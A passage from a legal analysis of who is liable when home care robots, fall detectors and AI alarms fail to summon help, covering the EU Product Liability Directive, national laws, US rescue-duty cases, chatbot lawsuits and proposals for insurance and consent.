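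Bold claims on a label hurt the maker more than cautious ones protect it. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Google's statement that the absence of an alert does not mean nothing has happened would count as part of the watch's presentation, but it would not decide the case. A maker is best protected if it promises no emergency function at all, as ElliQ's terms do by ruling out calls to 911. This could encourage companies to leave out a function that would save some lives.

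A product is not defective just because a better one exists. If Google's watch missed someone's cardiac arrest, the family could not win just by pointing to the DETECT project's 98% sensitivity. However, the family may not need to examine its own watch if another from the same production series has already been proven defective, because the preamble allows a court to treat both as defective. This follows a 2015 judgment of the Court of Justice, and the preamble mentions it in connection with products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Lawyers would dispute whether a fall alarm is comparable.

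### Harm from an illness the robot did not report

The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, caused by a defective product. It has no provision on whether a robot causes a death if a user's heart stops on its own and the robot fails to call an ambulance.

The smoke alarm example in the preamble to the EU's product liability directive is the best argument that the directive covers injuries a safety product fails to prevent. A smoke alarm does not start the fire, so the injury that follows its failure always has another origin. It would make little sense for lawmakers to count that failure as a sign of defectiveness and then refuse compensation because the fire caused the injury. The same reasoning applies when a robot fails to call for help and a stroke goes untreated or someone spends the night on the floor with a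 broken hip. On the other side, the preamble mentions smoke alarms only in explaining what a defect is, and the claimant must separately prove a causal link. The first argument is more convincing, but the Court of Justice may eventually have to confirm it.

Even if a missed illness counts in principle, the family must show that help would have made a difference. Two presumptions could help them, and the maker can try to rebut both. Under the first, once a defect has been established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". This suits cases where an alarm fails after a fall and the person is left on the floor for a long time. Dehydration, pressure sores and muscle breakdown are typical results, so the maker would have to show that something else, such as earlier illness, caused them.

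The presumption works badly for cardiac arrest. Death is consistent with a missed arrest, but most people die even when someone notices the arrest. On the Seattle figures, a working alarm would have prevented only 16 of 96 deaths. The preamble describes the presumption more narrowly than the article does, as covering harm that the defect typically causes. A maker could use the same figures to argue that a missed alarm does not typically cause the death.

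The second presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They have to show only that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the harm. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity and says that claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. It also says that national courts often require a high degree of probability, so the presumption would make claims easier to prove in those countries. It may still do little for a family's claim over an average cardiac arrest. If "likely" means more likely than not, European families would have to meet roughly the same standard as US families, and a 17% chance falls well short of it.

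Some national laws, notably in France, recognise loss of chance. It is unclear whether a lost chance can count as "death or personal injury" under the directive. A family may still be able to claim for it under national contract or fault rules, which the directive leaves in place.

### Getting the robot's records

A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

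This would have helped Steven Blair, who had to argue about a detection rate calculated from Philips's own figures, but it would probably not have helped Grace Aoki's daughters. MobileHelp had received no signal from her pendant, so it had little to disclose, and the main difficulty was that nobody knew when or how she died. A court might not consider this technical complexity, although the words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of difficulty.

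A robot maker only has to disclose evidence that it has, so it could try to avoid disclosure by keeping no records. The directive partly prevents this by having the court presume a defect if the law required the robot to log its operation and it had no means of doing so. The EU AI Act's logging duty will apply only to high-risk systems, and a companion robot may never be classed as one. If it isn't, the maker can still choose what to record.

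The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive also presumes that a product is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, and its preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that ignored every test fall might qualify, but one that worked one day and missed a fall the next probably would not. Manufacturers can also request disclosure, so a family that asks for the robot's logs will probably be asked for the injured person's medical records.

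### Updates, and the end of updates

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared only after the product left the factory. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the maker's control. Control lasts as long as the maker can send updates, itself or through another company. If a robot maker switched to a newer AI model and the robot then caught fewer falls, as happened with Gemini in Junca and Junca's tests, the maker could not defend itself by arguing that the robot had no defect when sold.

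The standard of safety can also rise. According to the notes to the German bill, if the maker still controls the robot when it causes an injury, the court judges the robot by the safety expectations at that time, and the maker is expected to adapt it to new safety requirements. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. These positions are consistent if a maker may stop providing updates but must pay for injuries that a necessary safety update would have prevented.

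The directive has no express rule for a company that shuts down its servers and leaves working robots unable to call anyone. The shutdown removes a related service that the company controlled, which suggests a defect. But a maker that has lost the ability to send updates no longer controls the robot, and a court might judge whether the robot was defective at the moment control ended. If the maker is insolvent, member states may compensate its victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

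A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is called the development risk defence, and it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew. It should rarely help an alarm maker, because researchers have published the main weaknesses of fall detectors, such as missing falls behind furniture and slow slides to the floor, and a few days of testing in a furnished bedroom would reveal them.

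### Who pays, and whether a contract can limit it

If the maker is outside the EU, as with the Korean doll Hyodol, the family can also sue the EU importer or the maker's authorised representative. If neither exists, they can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A shop becomes liable only if it is asked to name one of these companies or its own supplier and fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online platforms. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's robot counts as a manufacturer.

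Someone else's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If the robot called 20 minutes late and the son then slept through his phone, the maker would still be liable for all the harm the defect helped cause. The woman's own carelessness, however, can reduce her compensation. The preamble gives the example of an owner who fails to install an update. The rule requires fault on her part, and a court could easily find none if she is 84 and can't find the settings menu.

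Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, and national laws may not cap it either. The $250 cap in Loretta Lewis's contract and the $500 cap in the contract for Barker's alarm would have no effect on a claim under the directive, nor would a term that puts use of the robot entirely at the owner's risk. The bar covers only claims under the directive, so a monitoring centre could still try to cap what it pays for an operator's mistake, subject to national consumer law.

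Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. This right to sue normally ends ten years after the robot came onto the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. The German parliament passed its version on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). It is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

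Other countries will be late. In August, Reed Smith counted twelve with draft laws, including Germany, and expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to finish in the autumn. It found no public progress in five, including Greece and Spain. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. Januschewsky reports that the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. He is about to release his own app and advises small software companies to prepare as if the new law already applied. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a family in Vienna would have to rely on the old Austrian law until the new one passes. But judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

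Governments may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. Several differences have appeared anyway, and some would matter to the woman in the example:

| Issue | What differs |
|---|---|
| Proof in complex cases | The Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties might be enough to trigger the presumption |
| Development risk defence | Finland does not allow it; Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and others keep it |
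| Disclosure | Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents; Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and excludes fines for refusing |
| Liability of shops | Denmark's draft makes a distributor liable unless it can show that it was not at fault |
| Pain and suffering | Depends on national law; Germany's bill allows it under the general civil-law rules |

The Finnish draft could make it easier for a family to prove its case but harder to obtain the records. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to choose the most favourable country. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow a lower threshold for the presumptions, so the courts may have to decide whether the Swedish and Finnish wording is valid. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*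 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that the German and Slovak drafts leave out a rule on small software suppliers. That rule concerns who reimburses whom after the victim has been paid, so it would not affect the family.

Pain and suffering could be the largest part of a damages claim by someone who survives fourteen hours on the floor overnight, because her medical bills may be small or covered by public insurance. The directive leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law.

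### The United States

In the United States, state law governs product liability, and there is no general rule that software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later version of the summary that Judge Land relied on in Lewis's case, defines a product as tangible personal property and extends the term to other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar way. Because a robot is tangible, courts should rarely have difficulty treating its built-in software as part of a product, but they might with an app or cloud service that a family buys separately.

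Courts have disagreed about whether programs that only give information are products. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a mother sued over a scoring tool that New Jersey judges used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey held that the tool was not a product because it was neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed the product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

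Applied to a home robot, the Garcia distinction would treat a failure to call for help as a fault in how the machine works, while the maker could describe bad advice in conversation as expression. EU law draws a similar line between software and information. But it would be odd to hold a maker strictly liable for a robot that stayed silent and not for one that told its owner to lie down and rest.

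US and EU law differ less over contract terms than the alarm cases suggest. Under the Restatement (Third), a disclaimer does not defeat a product claim for personal injury from a new product, and US courts generally follow that rule. The liability caps in the alarm cases mostly limited claims over a service. A US family would therefore have good reason to base its claim on the robot rather than the monitoring centre. Beverly Green's similar claim, over a faulty control box, survived. In the EU, the maker's digital services count as part of the robot, so caps apply to less of the alarm chain.

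In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law. Congress has not passed it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass that year, would have made developers of some AI models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system. Such a rule would raise the question of whether a woman counts as a user if her son bought the robot that monitors her all day.

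California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A robot's maker could still argue that the robot was not defective or that an ambulance would have come too late, but not that the robot acted autonomously in failing to call for help. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. That leaves the Product Liability Directive as the main EU law that makes claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove.

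### Great Britain and South Korea

Because the UK left the EU before the new directive, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive, still applies in Great Britain. It covers "goods", and whether that includes downloaded software is disputed. A maker has a defence if the defect was absent when it supplied the product, so it could try to escape strict liability by blaming a later update. The Act has no presumptions to help claimants prove their case, but it does bar contract terms that limit liability. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review in 2025 that covers digital products and AI. Northern Ireland has to follow the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but Faegre Drinker found in June that it had made no significant progress. Once it implements the directive, robot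 owners there could have much stronger rights than those in Great Britain.

South Korea is a useful comparison because its local governments already give out care dolls and sensors. Its Product Liability Act covers manufactured movable goods, which would include a care doll such as Hyodol but probably not an app on its own. Contract terms that limit a maker's liability to consumers are void. If a maker knew of a defect and failed to act, and someone died or was seriously injured as a result, a court can award up to three times the loss. That could apply to a company that learned from its logs that a model update was missing falls and left the update in place.

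Under a 2017 amendment, the Korean Act also presumes a defect and causation if the claimant shows that the harm occurred during normal use, that its cause lay within the maker's control, and that such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect. The presumption suits a television that catches fire, since televisions don't normally do so. An old person who collapses alone may die whether or not a robot is in the room, so the family would struggle to meet the last condition, and probably the second. Korean law has no provision like the one on smoke alarms in Article 7.

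## How far the duty to call for help should reach

Suppose the 84-year-old woman's robot is a humanoid that her son bought her to fold laundry and carry shopping, not an alarm. Neither the advertising nor the manual mentions falls or emergencies. She collapses in front of its cameras. The robot has a microphone, an internet connection and an AI model that could probably describe the scene correctly if prompted, but it continues with the laundry and does not call for help.

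Most of the law on pendants and watches does little to help her, because the maker never took on the task of protecting her and the EU's provision on safety products covers only products whose purpose is to prevent harm. Her family would have to argue that the maker owed her a call for help because of what the robot could do, what she had come to expect of it, or what the maker knew.

### Strangers and the exceptions

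In the United States, section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out the rule that strangers have no duty to rescue one another. Pennsylvania's highest court applied the rule harshly in Yania v. Bigan (1959). Bigan urged a visitor to his land to jump into a trench of deep water and then let him drown. The court rejected the widow's claim.

Courts make exceptions for relationships in which one side depends on the other, such as innkeeper and guest or carrier and passenger. Someone who injures another person and leaves her helpless must take reasonable care to prevent further harm, even if the injury was not his fault. If the laundry robot had knocked the woman over, its maker would find it much harder to defend a design that did nothing afterward.

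Courts can add to the list of relationships. In 2018 California's Supreme Court added universities and their students during class activities, in the case of a student stabbed by a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. The court looked for dependence on one side and control on the other. The woman's family could say that she depends on the robot and that its maker controls the software. The maker would answer that she also depends on her telephone, and that she can switch the robot off, whereas a passenger has no control over an aeroplane. For a robot sold to do housework, the maker's answer is probably good enough.

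A few US states require bystanders to help. Minnesota's law applies to people at the scene of an emergency, who can comply by calling for help. A violation is only a petty misdemeanour. In France, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when they could do so or call for help without risk, faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. In Germany, the maximum is one year in prison.

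A robot can't commit a crime under these laws, and the maker's staff normally don't either, because the offences require a person to know about the danger. A French company can be guilty of a crime that its representatives commit on its behalf, whereas German criminal law punishes only individuals. The laws could apply to people in the alarm chain, such as a monitoring centre operator who hears a woman gasping and hangs up, or a son who reads the alert and ignores it. A maker could therefore keep its staff clear of these laws by ensuring that none of them sees the alerts.

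### Capability, reliance and knowledge

The moral case for a duty based on capability alone comes from an argument about easy rescues. The legal scholar Ernest Weinrib argued in 1980 that the law should require a rescue when it is almost no burden to the rescuer. Richard Epstein had objected a few years earlier that this principle has no obvious stopping point, because a law that can compel a small kindness to a stranger can also compel a small gift to charity. Weinrib's argument seems to fit the robot, since the camera and internet connection are already in the room.

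Calling for help is easy only if the robot can recognise an emergency. A human bystander can usually recognise a collapse, but in Junca and Junca's bedroom test, two detectors built specifically to find falls raised 14 and 24 false alarms a day. A maker that had to add emergency detection to a laundry robot would also have to test it, connect it to someone who will answer its calls, and retest it after each update, which amounts to developing a second product. A badly tested alarm in every household robot could do more harm than having no alarm.

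A narrower duty would avoid most of this difficulty. In Soldano v. O'Daniels (1983), a bartender had refused to call the police, or to let a customer use the phone to do so, while a man was being threatened in a bar across the road. A California appeals court held that the bartender had no general duty to rescue but could be liable for blocking the customer's call. By analogy, a robot that can make phone calls should call an ambulance when its owner asks for one, or tell her at once that it can't. The robot would not have to judge whether she is ill, and the maker would have trouble justifying a robot that can order groceries by voice but can't call an ambulance.

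Reliance is a limited basis for the duty. An owner may assume that a robot with eyes and a friendly voice would do something if she fell, but the undertaking rule doesn't cover that belief if the maker did nothing to encourage it. A failure-to-warn claim might cover it, because the maker may learn from customer feedback that people have put their emergency pendants away. The maker can address this at little cost by having the robot say during setup, and again whenever someone asks, that it will not call for help.

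Knowledge is the most promising of the family's three arguments, provided it is knowledge of this woman's emergency. General knowledge that some owners will come to harm is often not enough. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a driver using Apple's video-call app hit another family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock phones while their owners drove but had not used it. A California appeals court still held that Apple owed that family no duty.

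Some home robots have remote operators who could see an emergency. CLM reports that 1X Technologies' humanoid NEO does roughly 60% to 70% of its work by itself. A remote operator, who can see into the buyer's home, helps with the rest. If that operator watched the woman collapse and logged off, the no-rescue rule might in theory protect the company, but it is hard to imagine a judge treating the company as a stranger when its employee was working in her kitchen through the robot. It is less clear whether the company would count as knowing about the collapse if its software labelled the event "person on floor" in a log that nobody read. Courts usually attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but have had little reason to decide whether to do the same with information held by its software.

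### What courts have decided about AI developers that see danger

The lawsuits closest to this question involve chatbots and are usually modeled on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In that case, a patient told his therapist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a woman, and then killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect identifiable people whom a patient seriously threatens. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 US states now impose some such duty and another 17 allow therapists to give a warning.

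Lior, a law professor, argues that AI companies should have a limited duty of the same kind once their systems have flagged a user as dangerous. She sees three main difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms, and a broad duty could push companies into surveillance. It could also tempt them to stop monitoring, since they might not be liable for dangers they didn't know about. She replies that courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance when the risk is well known.

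A collapsed owner is an easier case than a violent user in most respects. The robot has to recognise a collapse that has already happened, the person in danger is the customer, and the ambulance service is the obvious place to call. A therapist who gives a warning breaks a patient's confidence to protect someone else, while the robot would be acting to protect its owner. However, the duty to warn in Tarasoff concerned danger to others, and in Bellah v. Greenson (1978) a California appeals court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist whose patient had killed herself. Lior thinks there are reasons to extend the duty to self-harm, perhaps with an emergency contact the user names in advance.

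As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held that an AI developer must alert anyone to a danger it has detected. The nearest ruling is the May 2025 order in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists among the order's holdings that the defendants owed a duty sufficient for a negligence claim. But the order decided only whether the complaint could go ahead, and the teenager's mother alleged that the chatbot had helped cause the death. A robot that failed to call for help during a heart attack would not have caused the heart attack. The case is unlikely to produce a more definite answer, because *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reported that it was heading for settlement.

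In a California state court case, a woman said that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI's systems had flagged his account, and the company had shut it and then reinstated it. Her lawyers argued that OpenAI had put her in danger and so could not deny a duty, according to a filing reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. They asked the judge to make OpenAI block the man and notify other potential victims and the police, according to the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge issued an emergency order keeping the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Such orders keep things as they are until a court can consider the claims properly, so this one is no precedent for a duty to warn.

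The facts most like a Tarasoff case come from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June, and its staff had debated telling the police. They decided that her messages didn't meet the company's threshold, which Lior describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Teachers and students who were at the school allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, Claims Journal reports. In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A ruling on that point could send the cases to Canada without deciding whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

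In a Florida case over a shooting at a university, OpenAI has denied the duty outright and said that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Decisions in other cases have been procedural. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because parallel state cases would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

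Laws in California and New York require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. This duty is modest, since the chatbot only has to give the user a phone number, which someone who is unconscious can't use.

### Misses, unwanted calls and who pays for each

Holding makers liable only for missed emergencies would give them a reason to design robots that call too often, because the emergency services pay for the unwanted calls. Suppose a million people wear a wrist detector, 1,000 of them have a cardiac arrest in a year, and detecting an arrest raises the chance of survival from 4% to 20%. Based on the figures for wrist devices in Hup and colleagues' comparison, moving from Google's settings to those of the Dutch DETECT project would catch about 308 more arrests and save about 49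 more people, but it would also add about 2 million unwanted calls.

If courts awarded $160,000 for each missed arrest, the loss-of-chance figure from the earlier example, the more sensitive setting would save the maker about $49 million. If each unwanted call cost $100, the public would pay about $205 million, or roughly $4.2 million for each extra survivor. That may well be worth it, since US regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $500 a call, the figure would be about $21 million per extra survivor, which is much harder to justify. The maker would choose the more sensitive setting in both cases, because the public pays for the calls. Charging makers for unwanted calls, as cities charge burglar alarm owners, would make them weigh unwanted calls against missed arrests.

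Under the ordinary causation rule, the manufacturer pays little in damages for missed cardiac arrests, so it has an incentive to set the robot's threshold for calling high enough to avoid complaints from dispatchers, though missed falls would cost it more.

Makers can also avoid both costs by leaving the feature out, as Intuition Robotics did with ElliQ, though it may have had other reasons. Google offers its pulse detector despite the legal risk, but it can afford a lawsuit that would put a small robotics company out of business. These are only two examples. If a company says its robot has no alarm, the customer can buy an alarm pendant instead. The worst result for a frail user is a robot whose advertising suggests protection but whose terms disclaim it, and freedom from liability would make such robots more common.

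### Proposals for dividing the cost

In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, law professor Frank Pasquale proposes that a vendor should be strictly liable when its machine replaces a professional, and liable only for carelessness when the machine assists one. He argues that strict liability would discourage companies from automating too early, and that legislatures could limit damages to avoid discouraging innovation too much.

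For alarms, the line would fall between a robot that dials 911 itself, replacing the monitoring centre's operator, and one that alerts the operator. The proposal would push makers towards a staffed centre, which also filters out most false alarms. The objection is that many of these robots replace nobody. Pasquale justifies compensation on the ground that a person in the loop might have avoided the harm, but the woman in the example had no such person. His rule would make the maker of her only protection pay more than a company that offered her nothing. The reply is that a maker selling an automatic call competes with staffed services and should not win customers merely because it owes less compensation when its robot fails.

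A second approach keeps negligence law and adds a safety standard that defines reasonable care. For alarm robots, the standard could limit missed falls in furnished rooms and unwanted calls per user-year, and require a loud warning when the connection drops. The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, deals mainly with hazards the robot itself creates, such as collisions. Without a suitable standard, a maker can't safely rely on doing what its competitors do. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the judge remarked that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new equipment.

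Some makers would want more than guidance and ask for protection from lawsuits if they meet the standard. A US law from 2000 similarly protects people who buy public defibrillators from liability when someone uses the device in an emergency, as long as they have maintained it and, where necessary, trained their staff. With such protection, a small company would know what it has to do, but any company that met the standard would have no legal reason to improve, and standards change more slowly than AI models. Legislators could make the protection lapse if the maker fails to repeat its tests after an update, and exclude from it any promise that goes beyond the standard.

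Protection from liability still leaves the injured woman without compensation, which is the argument for adding compulsory insurance or a fund. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with payments of up to €2 million for death or injury. The plan never became law. In the United States, a tax on each dose of childhood vaccine finances a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove carelessness. In return, the law restricts lawsuits against the makers.

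Compensating users for missed alarms need not be prohibitively expensive. With Google's detection rate, a million users and 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, a fund paying $160,000 for each missed arrest would pay out about $52 million a year, or a little over $4 per user per month. By comparison, ElliQ costs at least $40 a month. Covering falls would raise the cost, as would covering older customers, who have more arrests. Insurers would also need data on misses, which few makers have published. CLM describes an insurance market that is not ready. A manufacturer's liability policy may not anticipate a device whose behaviour changes after the sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. Compulsory insurance would at least force someone to set a price, and would protect users if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

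The table shows how each proposal would probably treat four failures, assuming that the family can prove the failure caused the harm.

| What went wrong | Strict liability for the maker | Negligence with a safety standard | Protection for makers that meet the standard, plus a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot missed a fall, and its tested miss rate met the standard | Maker pays | Usually nobody pays | Fund pays |
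| A new AI model missed more falls, and the maker had not retested | Maker pays and may recover from the supplier | Maker pays, and perhaps the supplier | Maker loses its protection and pays |
| The monitoring centre sent the ambulance to the wrong address | Maker pays if the law counts the centre as part of its product | Centre pays | Centre pays, unless the fund also covers services |
| The son ignored the alert | Maker pays if the robot should have tried someone else | Maker pays only if having no backup contact was careless | Fund pays, if it covers failures by contacts |

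The model supplier's share of liability depends on how closely it worked with the robot maker. Under US law, the seller of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the seller substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. In Garcia, the judge found that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" in Character.AI's model supported such a claim (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A supplier would have a good defence if it only sold access to a general model and the robot maker wrote its own instructions, but not if the supplier's engineers helped tune the fall detection.

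Liability is hardest to justify for the family. A son who agrees to receive alerts has arguably taken on the task of responding to them, but making relatives pay for a missed alert would discourage them from agreeing. In many US states, his carelessness could reduce his own share of the damages for his mother's death, which already seems severe enough.

### Refusing the call and refusing to be watched

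A competent adult may refuse medical help, even if refusing is unwise. If a woman sits up after a fall and says "don't call anyone", a robot that phones an ambulance anyway overrides a choice that paramedics would have to respect, so the duty to call should normally end when she refuses. But a stroke or a blow to the head can make someone sound sure while badly confused, and no robot can reliably assess her capacity to decide. A reasonable design would accept the refusal, ask again after a few minutes, and alert a contact she had approved beforehand if her answers stopped making sense.

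When a patient can't respond and nobody knows of a refusal, the law generally presumes that she would accept emergency treatment, so a robot that gets no answer should call for help. A patient with an order against resuscitation may not want an ambulance when her heart stops, but she would still want one for a broken hip. A manufacturer that asks about such orders during setup has to give the robot a way to tell these situations apart. If the manufacturer doesn't ask, the robot will sometimes call a crew against the patient's wishes. The crew can check the order on arrival, so an unwanted call is usually a less serious mistake than failing to call.

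Any duty to detect emergencies also assumes that the woman has agreed to be watched. Blake (2020), in *Regulating Care Robots*, compares a robot that records everything to a doctor who installs a camera in a patient's home and watches her bathe, and warns that patients who don't trust their carers may mislead them or avoid care. Blake's proposals assume that a health professional prescribes the robot. The woman's son bought hers online, so nobody with professional duties explained it to her, and paying for it doesn't entitle him to consent for her.

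EU data protection law relaxes its strict rules on health data when someone's life is at stake and she cannot consent. That would cover the data in the emergency call, but not the months of filming before it, for which the maker would normally need her explicit consent. Visitors and home carers have not consented to being filmed. In Illinois, a company that collects biometric data such as facial geometry without written consent owes $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, as CLM notes, so a maker that keeps the camera running to avoid lawsuits over missed emergencies may be sued over the biometric data it collects.

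OpenAI's Trusted Contact, announced in May 2026, is one model for combining consent with an alert. According to Rinkerman, adults can name someone the company may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. A robot could similarly ask its owner whom to call, which rooms it may watch, and at what hours. It should ask in plain words and not rely on the affection that companion robots are designed to win.

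If a user bars the robot from her bedroom, the manufacturer should not be liable for a fall the robot misses there, unless the app still tells her son that she is protected. The robot can tell her what it will no longer detect and, if she agrees, tell him too, so that he knows to start phoning in the evenings again.
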